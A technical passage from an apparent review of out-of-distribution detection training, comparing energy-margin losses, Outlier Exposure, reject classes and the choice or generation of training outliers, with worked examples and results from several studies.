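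Before fine-tuning, the model assigned higher probability to SVHN house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on, and its AUROC on SVHN was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. Fine-tuning with the margin loss raised this to 75.8%. The ranking was much better, but the model was still not a usable detector at a strict threshold, because catching 95% of the house numbers meant wrongly flagging 86.9% of normal images, down from 98.8%. Averaged over eight outlier sets, the AUROC rose from 65.8% to 83.7%. CIFAR-100 remained hard, at 68.5%.

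Language models also estimate likelihoods, but they predict each word or character from a fixed list, so Hendrycks and colleagues could use the uniform target again, at every position in an unfamiliar text.

### Two limits on energy

The uniform-target loss leaves the overall level of the logits free, and energy depends on that level. Liu and colleagues therefore train the energy directly, with one limit for normal data and another for outliers:

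$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{in}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{out}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\big]$$

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" adds a margin loss to the cross-entropy with a weight of 0.1. The loss penalizes a normal image if its energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$ and an outlier if its energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. Normal inputs should have low energy, so $m_{\text{in}}$ has to be lower than $m_{\text{out}}$. The best $m_{\text{in}}$ was −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and the best $m_{\text{out}}$ was −5 for both.

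Liu and colleagues had also tried a single hinge on the gap, $\max(0, E(x_{\text{in}}) - E(x_{\text{out}}) + m)$. With this loss, the difference between the energies could settle while the energies themselves did not, probably because the loss doesn't fix their overall level. Adding 100 to every logit for every input lowers all energies by 100, which leaves the gap unchanged. The cross-entropy also stays the same, because softmax is unaffected by a shift common to all the logits. The loss is therefore the same for energies of −23 and −5 as for −123 and −105, and neither of its terms stops the network from drifting between them. Two fixed limits prevent this drift, and Liu and colleagues found that training became more stable with them.

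In the paper's example pair from an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the object photograph had an energy of −11.19, which is 11.81 above its limit of −23. The house number had an energy of −7.11, which is 2.11 below its limit of −5. The loss is 11.81² + 2.11², or about 143.9, and 14.4 after weighting. The normal image contributes about 139.5 of the unweighted loss and the house number about 4.5, so at first the loss mainly pushes the energy of normal data down.

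The paper's main text appears to swap the two limits when it lists the values searched, giving −3, −5 and −7 for normal data and −15 to −27 for outliers. The appendix lists them correctly. The example confirms this, because both images would already satisfy limits of −5 for normal data and −23 for outliers, so the loss would be zero.

The derivative of the energy with respect to the logit $f_k$ is $-p_k$, so for the house number the weighted penalty has a gradient of $0.42\,p_k$ on each logit. This gradient is largest on the winning logit. Unlike the gradient of an entropy penalty, it does not vanish as the prediction saturates, because its size depends on the energy and not on the confidence. The gradients for all the classes sum to 0.42, so gradient descent can lower the whole set of logits, whereas the gradients of the uniform-target loss sum to zero.

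However, a network can meet the energy limit for an outlier and still classify it confidently. Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier a logit of 4 for truck and −5 for every other class. The energy is −4.0, above the limit of −5, so the penalty is zero, but the predicted probability of truck is 99.9%. A network trained this way may separate outliers well by energy and still give them high class probabilities, so the detector has to use the energy as its score.

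### Energy margins against Outlier Exposure

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks with each loss for ten epochs, using images from 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers. On CIFAR-10, the share of outliers missed at the 95% threshold was 3.3% with the energy margins and 8.5% with Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, the shares were 47.6% and 58.1%.

The CIFAR-100 advantage comes largely from one of the six test sets. The miss rate fell by 37 points on house numbers, from 65.9% to 29.0%, but by an average of only about 5 points on the other five sets. The comparison also changes the detection score as well as the training loss, because the networks trained with Outlier Exposure used confidence and the others used energy. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, so the results do not show the variation between runs.

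Two later groups repeated the comparison and got different results. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) used 300,000 training outliers. *Optimizing Three Critical Factors for Practical and Effective OOD Detection Fine-tuning* (Choi, Chung and Jeong, 2023) used 30,000 and a different network, ResNet-18. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over each group's own test outliers.

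| Comparison | CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10, energy margins | CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-100, energy margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98.3 | 98.9 | 85.2 | 88.5 |
| Tamang and colleagues | 98.7 | 98.7 | 88.5 | 87.6 |
| Choi, Chung and Jeong | 95.4 | 96.8 | 82.0 | 86.1 |

FPR95 shows the same disagreement. On CIFAR-100, Tamang and colleagues measured 48.9% with the energy margins and 42.1% with Outlier Exposure, while Choi, Chung and Jeong measured 43.6% and 53.4%. The choice of network cannot fully explain the difference, because Tamang and colleagues also tried ResNet-18 and the energy margins did worse with it too. The training outliers, test sets and batch sizes also differed between the two studies. Limits tuned for one set-up may also suit another badly, since −27 is hard to reach for a network whose logits are naturally small.

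Tamang and colleagues did find an advantage for energy on ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, where the AUROC was 90.9% compared with 88.8%. Energy margins look like a reasonable choice that often improves on the uniform target, but the evidence doesn't support expecting gains as large as the original one in general. There is little reason to prefer either for classification accuracy, which differed by less than one percentage point in all three comparisons on the two CIFAR sets, and not always in the same direction.

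### Later variants

Some later work keeps the energy hinges and changes how much each outlier counts. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, observed that a collection of training outliers is usually unbalanced across the classifier's classes. A web collection might contain many images that resemble trucks and few that resemble frogs, and the truck-like images would then dominate a loss that treats all outliers alike. Their loss corrects for this by using a different prior probability for each class. They report better detection than with the original energy loss in ordinary image classification, classification with very unequal class sizes, and semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel.

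Tamang and colleagues returned to confidence, keeping the uniform-target loss and adding a hinge penalty that encourages higher confidence on normal images than on outliers. Their method subtracts each outlier's confidence from each normal image's, sets negative differences to zero, squares the rest and combines them into one number, D. The penalty is max(0, m − D), where m is the margin.

The published formula for D sums over all pairs but divides only by the number of normal images. With 128 images of each kind in a batch, as in the paper's experiments, D would reach a margin of 0.5 when the typical gap in confidence was only about 0.06, so the penalty would switch off almost immediately. If the formula divided by the number of pairs instead, the typical gap would have to reach about 0.71, which seems closer to the stated aim of a wide separation.

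With m fixed at 0.5, the method lowered FPR95 relative to Outlier Exposure alone from 6.2% to 5.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.1% to 41.5% on CIFAR-100. Choosing the best m for each dataset and network lowered the CIFAR-100 figure to 37.5%. But Tamang and colleagues chose those values using performance on the test outliers, so 37.5% is too optimistic for unseen outliers. At the fixed margin, the method did worse than Outlier Exposure on both CIFAR datasets with another network, DenseNet-121. A more cautious reading is that the extra hinge gives a small gain in some settings.

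*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes a rule that sets the margin to the difference between a high and a low percentile of the scores, rather than to a constant. If the scores at those percentiles are 5 and 2, the margin is 3. The user doesn't have to guess a value on an unfamiliar scale, and the margin can adjust as training changes the scores. However, the user still has to choose the two percentiles, and the margin shrinks towards zero if the scores bunch together.

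### Margins between the classes

In ordinary classification, "margin" has an older meaning, the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the others. A loss based on this margin needs no outliers, but it may still help with detection because it changes how confident the network becomes on its training data.

*A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* (2025) argues for a margin loss using a four-class example. If the logits are 1 for the correct class and −1 for the other three, the answer is clearly right, but the cross-entropy is still 0.34, and further training will widen the gap between the logits. A margin loss with a required lead of 0.5 is already zero. The paper argues that cross-entropy's constant pressure towards extreme confidence on every training image carries over to unfamiliar images.

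For each wrong class i, such a loss computes the error

$$e_i = \max(0,\; f_i - f_y + \mu)$$

where $f_y$ is the logit of the correct class and μ is the required lead. The standard multi-class margin loss averages these errors over all the classes. Suppose there are 100 classes and a single wrong one falls short of the required gap by 0.2. The average is 0.002, so the gradient almost disappears before the network has finished learning. This helps to explain why the standard loss gives poor accuracy when there are many classes. The paper's replacement, the high error margin loss, averages only the errors that are at least as large as the mean error. In this example it stays at 0.2.

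The required lead can be small. The paper sets it to √(2,000/n) for n training images, which gives 0.2 for CIFAR-10. Wan and colleagues derive bounds that relate a margin to the largest softmax probability. In a simple version with ten classes, a lead of exactly 0.2 over the runner-up gives a confidence between 12%, if all the other classes tie, and 55%, if the remaining eight have almost no probability. The loss therefore allows modest confidence even on correctly classified training images. In the paper's tests, larger margins made unknown classes harder to detect by confidence, because they led the network to produce larger logits and so more extreme probabilities.

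The experiments covered five datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, with three networks for each. The high error margin loss was better than cross-entropy at rejecting unknown classes in 14 of the 15 cases, but its accuracy on ordinary test images was about 1% lower. Four of the seven outlier sets in each case were synthetic, such as noise, blobs and shuffled pixels, so the averages are weaker evidence about realistic outliers than the count suggests. Neither this loss nor the competing losses used outliers in training, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of training on outliers this loss could replace.

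## What the losses estimate

Networks trained with the uniform-target loss often detect outliers about as well as those trained with energy margins, although the two losses have different targets. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) explains much of this similarity. It works out what each loss would train a network to estimate, given enough data and capacity to reach the lowest possible expected loss. The result always combines the same two quantities.

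One is the in-distribution probability, q. Suppose someone mixes normal images and training outliers in a single pool and draws the image x. Then q is the probability that x came from the normal data:

$$q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of normal data and training outliers, and λ is the ratio of outliers to normal images in the pool. If the pool has equal numbers of both and x is three times as likely under the normal data as under the outliers, q is 0.75.

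The other quantity is the class probability $c_k$, the probability that x belongs to class k if x is in-distribution. The largest $c_k$ is c.

An ordinary classifier estimates only the class probabilities. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) gives a case where this makes confidence useless for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. If an input fits all K known classes equally well, the confidence is 1/K, whether the input has a 1% or a 99% chance of belonging to an unknown class.

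### The best prediction under the uniform-target loss

At a given input x, a share q of the training weight comes from labelled images and a share 1 − q from outliers. The expected loss at x is therefore

$$-q\sum_k c_k \log p_k \;-\; (1-q)\sum_k \frac{1}{K}\log p_k \;=\; -\sum_k \Big(q\,c_k + \frac{1-q}{K}\Big)\log p_k$$

The numbers in the last bracket add up to 1, so the right-hand side is the cross-entropy from one probability distribution to another. It is lowest when the two distributions are equal:

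$$p_k^* = q\,c_k + \frac{1-q}{K}$$

The best prediction is the class probabilities weighted by q, the probability that the input is in-distribution, plus the remaining 1 − q split equally among the classes. Suppose a ten-class network is given a picture with q = 0.6 and a 0.99 probability of being a truck if it is in-distribution. The ideal confidence in "truck" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4/10 = 0.634. A picture that is certainly in-distribution but hard to classify could have the same ideal confidence.

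The loss weight λ acts like the ratio of outliers to normal images, so at an input where the two have equal density, q is 1/2 for λ = 1 and 2/3 for λ = 0.5. Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for images.

### The best energy under the two limits

Between the two energy limits both hinges are active, so the expected penalty at x is $q(E - m_{\text{in}})^2 + (1-q)(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

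$$E^* = q\,m_{\text{in}} + (1-q)\,m_{\text{out}}$$

The best energy is the average of the two limits, weighted by q. With Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 limits of −23 and −5, the best energy is −14 for an input with q = 0.5 and −21.2 for one with q = 0.9.

Energy falls steadily as q rises, so ranking inputs by their ideal energy is the same as ranking them by q. A binary discriminator is a much simpler model, with one output, trained to distinguish normal data from training outliers. Under the usual logistic loss, its optimal output is q, so it ideally gives the same ranking. In this sense, the energy loss trains a binary discriminator inside the classifier.

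Without the squares on the hinges, the expected penalty would be linear in the energy between the limits, so the best energy would jump from one limit to the other at q = 0.5. The ideal network would then give inputs with q = 0.6 and q = 0.9 the same energy, so it could not rank them.

The energy term does not constrain the class probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit can produce any energy without changing those probabilities. The ideal network therefore predicts $c_k$ even for an outlier, as if it were normal data.

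### Three scores that rank inputs differently

A third way to use training outliers is to add a reject class. The network has K + 1 outputs, every training outlier has the label K + 1, and training uses ordinary cross-entropy. The ideal network gives the reject class a probability of 1 − q and each ordinary class a probability of $q\,c_k$. A detector can use either of these, so the three kinds of training lead to three detection scores, with low values marking outliers:

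| Score | Formula | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator score | $q$ | Binary discriminator; energy margins; one minus the reject-class probability |
| Product score | $q\,c$ | Largest probability among the ordinary classes of a network with a reject class |
| Uniform-target confidence | $q\,c + (1-q)/K$ | Outlier Exposure |

With ten classes, the scores can put the same three pictures in three different orders:

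| Picture | q | c | Discriminator score | Product score | Uniform-target confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear truck, doubtful origin | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.634 |
| B: probably normal, ambiguous class | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| C: almost certainly normal, less ambiguous | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.604 | 0.605 |

Picture A looks the most like an outlier to the discriminator score and the least like one to the uniform-target confidence.

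If the test outliers come from the same source as the training outliers, the discriminator score is the best of the three for detection. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the ratio of the two densities detects the most outliers of any score at every false-alarm rate. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score ranks the inputs, and q ranks them exactly as the density ratio does. Changing λ changes the values of q but not their order. It can change the order under the other two scores, because a larger λ gives the density ratio more influence relative to the class probability.

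Bitterwolf and colleagues construct a case in which the uniform-target confidence fails. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin from a photograph. Half the photographs show the national side, and half show the common side, which is the same for every country. The training outliers are poker chips. For both the common side and a poker chip, the best prediction is 1/K for each of the K countries. With 20 countries, both have a confidence of 5%, so no threshold can separate them. The product score is 5% for the common side and close to zero for the chip, and the discriminator score separates them easily.

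### Rejecting wrong labels as well

The product score is the probability that the input is in-distribution and the network's top label is right. It suits a system for which accepting an outlier is exactly as bad as mislabelling a normal image. The uniform-target loss treats every outlier as having a random label, and if that were true, the resulting confidence would have a similar meaning.

Other users may care more about one kind of mistake. Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best rule for any choice of costs, which is to reject an input when

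$$a\,(1 - c) + b\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > t$$

where a, b and the threshold t depend on the costs. The first term is the risk of a wrong label, and the second grows with the evidence that the input is an outlier. *SCOD* (2024) derives a rule of the same linear form and concludes that existing outlier detectors are suboptimal for the combined task.

At any single threshold, though, the product score follows a rule of this form. Rejecting an input when qc < t is the same as rejecting it when (1 − c) + t(1 − q)/q > 1 − t. But the threshold also fixes how the two risks trade off. A user who weighs the risks differently can still estimate q and c with the same network, but has to combine them in another way.

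### A comparison under equal conditions

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested how closely trained networks follow this theory. They trained most of the methods from scratch, with the same network, schedule and data augmentation, and set λ to 1. For the energy model, they instead fine-tuned an ordinary classifier for ten epochs. The training outliers were about nine million photographs from OpenImages, a public collection, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, the usual choice, had withdrawn it because it contained offensive images.

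They also trained a binary discriminator and a classifier as one network, with shared weights up to the last layer. The table gives FPR95, which here is the percentage of outliers missed.

| Method and score | CIFAR-10, average of seven outlier sets | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-100, average of six outlier sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 53.0 | 47.9 | 60.4 | 67.6 |
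| Energy margins, energy | 18.6 | 10.4 | 65.6 | 35.9 |
| Outlier Exposure, confidence | 15.2 | 9.6 | 54.1 | 35.0 |
| Reject class, discriminator score | 18.8 | 2.4 | 72.0 | 31.1 |
| Reject class, product score | 16.5 | 7.5 | 55.2 | 33.3 |
| Shared network, discriminator score | 19.6 | 4.7 | 77.5 | 31.9 |
| Shared network, product score | 16.0 | 8.6 | 58.8 | 33.0 |

The averages are similar for all methods that use outliers, and far below the ordinary classifier's. But three of the seven CIFAR-10 outlier sets are easy. These methods missed 0% to about 2% of the outliers in the sets of uniform noise, smoothed noise and LSUN classroom scenes, so the averages make detection look better than it is on harder sets.

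CIFAR-100 images were much harder to detect. The CIFAR-10 detectors missed 54% to 78% of them, compared with 60% for the ordinary classifier. Outlier Exposure helped a little, but every method that used the discriminator score or energy did worse than no outlier training. A likely reason is that these networks learned what distinguishes CIFAR-10 from OpenImages. CIFAR-100 shares its source and style with CIFAR-10, so its images probably had a high q. They could still be partly distinguished by the class probability c, which both the product score and the uniform-target confidence use.

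The discriminator score worked better on house numbers. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, the reject-class network missed 11.6% of them using the discriminator score and 37.1% using the product score, which accounts for the discriminator score's lower average in the last column.

Some of these differences are larger than chance would produce. Over five training runs on CIFAR-10, the reject class with the discriminator score had an average miss rate of 19.2% (standard deviation 0.3 points), compared with 16.0% (0.6) for the reject class with the product score and 15.5% (0.3) for Outlier Exposure. The discriminator score was clearly worse on this mix of outliers, but the gap between the other two methods is too small to matter.

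Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers. The average miss rate for CIFAR-10 fell to between 7.4% and 9.0%, and the rate on CIFAR-100 images fell to between 24% and 30%. The choice of outliers therefore affected the miss rate far more than the choice of loss did. Averaged over five combinations of normal data and training outliers, including one based on ImageNet, the miss rates were between 18.4% and 19.6% for Outlier Exposure, the reject class and the shared network, compared with 60.8% for ordinary classifiers.

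In the experiments, a shared network did better than a classifier and a discriminator trained separately and then combined, though in theory the two approaches should do equally well with ideal networks. Under the same score, the average miss rate on CIFAR-10 was 16.1% for the shared network and 21.4% for the separate networks. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 33.1% and 41.9%. Training on both tasks evidently helped the shared network learn features useful for each.

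A discriminator can also learn from normal images without class labels. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had labels, the shared network, using the product score, missed 29.7% of outliers and classified 86.7% of test images correctly. Outlier Exposure, which could use only the labelled images, missed 86.4% of outliers and classified 72.5% of test images correctly.

The weight λ had little effect on CIFAR-10, where the average miss rate of Outlier Exposure stayed between 14% and 17% for λ from 0.1 to 2. On CIFAR-100, the average miss rate fell from 52.4% at λ = 0.1 to 35.0% at λ = 1 and 33.3% at λ = 2.

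For an unknown situation, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the product score, with either a reject class or a shared network. They argue that it still works when the training outliers are unrepresentative, but the evidence is mixed. With house numbers as the only training outliers, the shared network's average AUROC on other outliers was 58.5% with the discriminator score and 90.2% with the product score. With the reject class, the product score also raised the AUROC, from 83.6% to 89.6%, but it worsened the average miss rate at the 95% threshold from 54.3% to 63.0%.

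### Conflicting verdicts on the reject class

Among earlier studies, Lee and colleagues tried a reject class and found it worse than the uniform-target loss. Dhamija and colleagues objected that a reject class forces all outliers into one region of the network's feature space. A reject class also came last in Vyas and colleagues' ablation.

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*. They trained CIFAR classifiers with a reject class and 100,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, and used the reject-class probability as the detection score. On CIFAR-10, their FPR95 (here the false-alarm rate) was 2.0% for house numbers and 0.2% for Places365, compared with 4.8% and 17.3% for Outlier Exposure.

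However, they copied the image results for Outlier Exposure from the original paper instead of rerunning the training, so their comparison mixes the effect of the reject class with other differences in training. On text, the reject class did better on all five outlier sets for newsgroup posts, but for film reviews its false-alarm rate on image captions was 70.9%, compared with 33.0% for Outlier Exposure.

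The large advantage disappeared when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both methods the same way. Narasimhan and colleagues also found little difference on a measure that counts both wrong labels and accepted outliers, where lower is better. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the measure averaged 0.265 over five outlier sets with a reject class, 0.267 with a separate discriminator output and 0.268 with Outlier Exposure. The average was 0.344 using the confidence of an ordinary classifier.

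The studies' conclusions probably conflict because they filled the reject class with very different data. Vyas and colleagues used classes that closely resemble the normal ones, Lee and colleagues used generated images, and Thulasidasan and colleagues used a broad web collection. The choice of score also matters. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiment, a single reject-class network missed 72.0% of CIFAR-100 images with the discriminator score and 55.2% with the product score.

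A reject class is a natural choice when the outliers are known in advance. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, calls it "an upper bound of sorts" in that situation, which is consistent with the optimality of the discriminator score. However, the study found that adding a class to an already fine-tuned model disrupts its features, so it restarted training from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Outlier Exposure does not require this restart.

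### Regions without training data

The derivations don't cover inputs that have zero density under both the normal data and the training outliers, because the formula for q becomes 0/0. The expected loss has no term for such an input, so every prediction is equally good. The network's output there depends on its inductive bias, meaning the way its architecture and training procedure extend a pattern beyond the examples.

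Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) showed this in two dimensions in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*. Their normal data formed two round clusters, one per class, centred 20 units apart. They placed training outliers only around the edges of the clusters, then tested points throughout a square 100 units wide. The network trained with the uniform-target loss was highly confident at many points far from the clusters. A network with a reject class labelled the distant points as outliers.

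The ReLU theorem helps explain the difference. Far out along a ray, the network predicts the class whose logit has the largest slope. A prediction stays uniform only if all K logits have the same slope, which is very unlikely unless training enforces it. A reject class only needs the largest slope. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this, but the reject class is much more likely to have the largest slope by chance than all K slopes are to be equal. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, had the same problem to a lesser degree.

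When the training outliers covered the whole square, both methods worked and neither was clearly better. But no collection can fill the space of images as densely as points can fill a square. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest drawing training outliers from a distribution that covers every possible input, so that q is defined everywhere. Uniform noise meets this condition because it can produce any image, but the chance of it producing anything like a photograph is so small that a training run will never contain one.

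Models that share an optimum can still behave in opposite ways on images about which training gives them almost no information. Uniform noise has the same density everywhere, so a discriminator trained to separate CIFAR-10 from noise should, in theory, rank images exactly as the density of CIFAR-10 does. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves the related result that this density is the best possible score if the outliers are uniform. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared such a discriminator with PixelCNN++, a density model. Both separated CIFAR-10 from noise perfectly, but they differed on real photographs. On house numbers, the discriminator's AUROC was 71.2% and the density model's was 7.1%. On LSUN scenes, the discriminator's was 34.7% and the density model's was 89.0%.

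Even with plentiful training outliers, a network may learn an irrelevant difference between them and the in-distribution data. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that resizing the outliers with a different method is enough to cause this. The discriminator then separates the training data perfectly by the traces of resizing and does not generalize to other outliers.

A mismatch between training and test outliers also reduces the benefit of learning q. Narasimhan and colleagues compared a rule that learned the density ratio from outliers with one that instead used a score from a classifier trained only on normal data. When the training and test outliers came from the same source, the learned ratio averaged 0.213 on their combined measure, better than the other rule's 0.232. When the training outliers were 300,000 random web images, the two rules nearly tied, at 0.255 and 0.254.

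Handwritten digits are a simple example of such a mismatch. In tests reported in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Outlier Exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes but not on MNIST, probably because MNIST's digits differ so much from natural images.

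## Choosing or generating the training outliers

The losses constrain a network only where it has training data, so the location of the training outliers matters. Lee and colleagues illustrated this with two Gaussian clusters, one per class, in a square 100 units wide. They trained a small network with the uniform-target loss and 100 outliers. When the outliers came from the whole square, the network stayed overconfident near the clusters. When all 100 came from a central square 40 units wide, the network was confident only on the clusters and uncertain everywhere else, even in the outer area, which contained no outliers.

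The central square has 16% of the area, so the same 100 points fill it about six times as densely. Lee and colleagues expected that enough points from the whole square would work as well, but sampling that many is impractical for images. They proposed putting the outliers near the normal data and relying on the outliers' effect to spread outwards.

A classifier trained to be uncertain on outliers is not always uncertain on other out-of-distribution inputs. Vernekar and colleagues found this when they placed outliers only around the edges of their clusters. Lee and colleagues' outliers filled a wider area, which may explain why they got a different result.

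### Generating boundary samples

To make outliers of this kind for images, Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN). It consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Their generator minimises

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\log(1 - D(x))\big]$$

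where G is the distribution of generated images and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. The KL term is small if the classifier is unsure about the image, which steers the generator away from the middle of any class. The other term is small if the image passes for real, which keeps the generator close to the data. The compromise should lie at the edge of the normal data. Each training step updates the discriminator, then the generator and then the classifier, which treats the generated images as its training outliers.

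This method raised the share of LSUN scenes that a CIFAR-10 classifier detected from 14.0% to 39.1%, at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. Training on house numbers had made detection worse. However, Lee and colleagues again tuned their settings on samples from each outlier set used for testing.

Vernekar and colleagues doubted that the generator finds the whole boundary. They tested it in two dimensions with a classifier that had not already been trained on outliers near the data. Even after much tuning, the generated points lay close to the clusters but covered only part of the boundary. The generator had appeared to cover all of it in Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional demonstration, but that classifier had already been trained on such outliers, which could lead the generator to the right places. If the generator misses part of the boundary in two dimensions, it is unlikely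 to do better with images. Vernekar and colleagues suspect that the loss pushes the generator towards places where the classifier is unsure without making it cover all of them.

In a follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) made boundary samples with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. They shifted real images in directions that the autoencoder cannot reproduce, which mostly changed the background. Their model describes a 784-pixel handwritten digit with eight numbers, so a generator has at least 776 independent directions of this kind to cover. They also decoded points from the edge of the compressed space, which changed the object itself.

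With digits as normal data and handwritten letters as outliers, the new method had an FPR95 of 1.6%, compared with 31.0% for Lee and colleagues' method. This suggests that better coverage helps, but the new method also replaced the uniform target with a reject class, and the experiments used only small greyscale images.

### Real and varied outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that generating outliers was unnecessary. They ran Lee and colleagues' code with its default settings and tested one network on every outlier set, instead of tuning a new one for each. On CIFAR-10, the generated outliers raised FPR95 (here the false-alarm rate) from 32.3% to 37.3%, although AUROC improved slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same network on real web images then lowered FPR95 to 11.8% and raised AUROC to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 66.6% for the ordinary classifier, 66.2% with generated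 outliers and 49.0% after adding the real ones. Image generators have improved a lot since then, so these results are stronger evidence against that particular GAN than against generated outliers in general.

Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding Gaussian noise to the normal images, but the classifier soon memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers.

To test whether more varied outliers help, they trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Random guessing would score about 17%, since there was one outlier for every five normal images. AUPR was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes barely helped. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so adding classes also adds images unless the total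 is held fixed.

Other results suggest that the variety of the outliers matters more than their number. Using CIFAR-10's 50,000 images from ten classes as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. But 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as the much larger sample in the main experiments, which was about 1% of the collection.

The training outliers do not have to resemble the outliers that appear later. Training a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers reduced its false-alarm rate when rejecting emoji from 11.4% to 0.3%. In preliminary tests on MNIST digits, the same photographs raised AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%, so the later study's lack of improvement on MNIST may depend on the set-up.

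The outliers' similarity to the normal data seems to matter more than their source. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the outliers to look more like the normal text. Otherwise a network can achieve a low loss by learning a superficial difference, such as formatting, that is of little use for detecting other outliers. For film reviews, using books from Project Gutenberg as the training outliers instead of Wikipedia sentences raised the average AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

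But outliers closer to the in-distribution data are not always better for training. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried hard-example mining, which gives more weight to the outliers that the network currently handles worst. Detection improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse on noise, apparently because training that emphasizes difficult photographs teaches the network less about images that don't resemble photographs.

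### Replacing 80 Million Tiny Images

Much of this evidence comes from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that has been withdrawn. Its replacements include OpenImages and a reduced version of ImageNet, which Ming, Fan and Li (2022) used for their CIFAR classifiers in *POEM*. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) used WebVision in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*. WebVision's images were found by searching Flickr and Google for the thousand ImageNet categories. They removed 491,000 images related to their test subjects, which left about 1.9 million.

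Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) still trained on the old collection in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Results from the two periods are hard to compare. Ordinary Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100 missed 19.5% of outliers in Ming and colleagues' experiments and 43.1% in Wang and colleagues'. The networks, test sets and training outliers all differed, so only comparisons within a paper are very informative about a method.

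### Selecting informative outliers

Once a network handles most training outliers easily, training on additional random ones improves it little. POEM, a method from Ming and colleagues, draws a pool of 400,000 outliers and selects 50,000 of them for each epoch. It needs no data beyond what Outlier Exposure uses.

POEM uses a linear model on the classifier's internal features to give each candidate outlier a logit f, where positive values indicate an outlier and negative values a normal image. It selects the images with the smallest |f|, because these are the ones the model is least sure about. An image with a logit of 0.2 has a 55% probability of being an outlier and is informative, while one with a logit of 3 has a 95% probability and would add little. POEM also passes over outliers with strongly negative logits, such as −3, which the model classifies as normal. This gives some protection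 against normal images hidden in the pool, but it also excludes the outliers that the model most confidently misclassifies.

If the linear model is wrong about where the boundary lies, selecting by its best estimate could keep missing the useful outliers. POEM therefore maintains a probability distribution over the model's weights and selects outliers using one set of weights drawn at random each epoch, a technique called Thompson sampling. Where the model has little data, the selection varies from draw to draw. The classifier then trains for an epoch with the energy margins, and POEM revises the distribution using the updated features of recent images.

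Ming and colleagues compared this with random selection under the same energy loss. On CIFAR-100, the share of outliers missed fell from 19.3% to 15.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points over five runs. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 4.6% to 2.5%. Training on three times as many random outliers only lowered the CIFAR-100 figure to 19.2%, so the gain comes from which outliers the network is trained on rather than how many. Training with this method took 10.3 hours instead of 5.0.

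The advantage was smaller in Wang and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-100, POEM missed 34.8% of outliers and random selection with the energy loss missed 36.3%. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 images as outliers, POEM missed 35.1% and plain Outlier Exposure missed 29.4%. Evidently, choosing training outliers near the boundary does not guarantee better detection of near outliers.

### Mixing outliers with normal images

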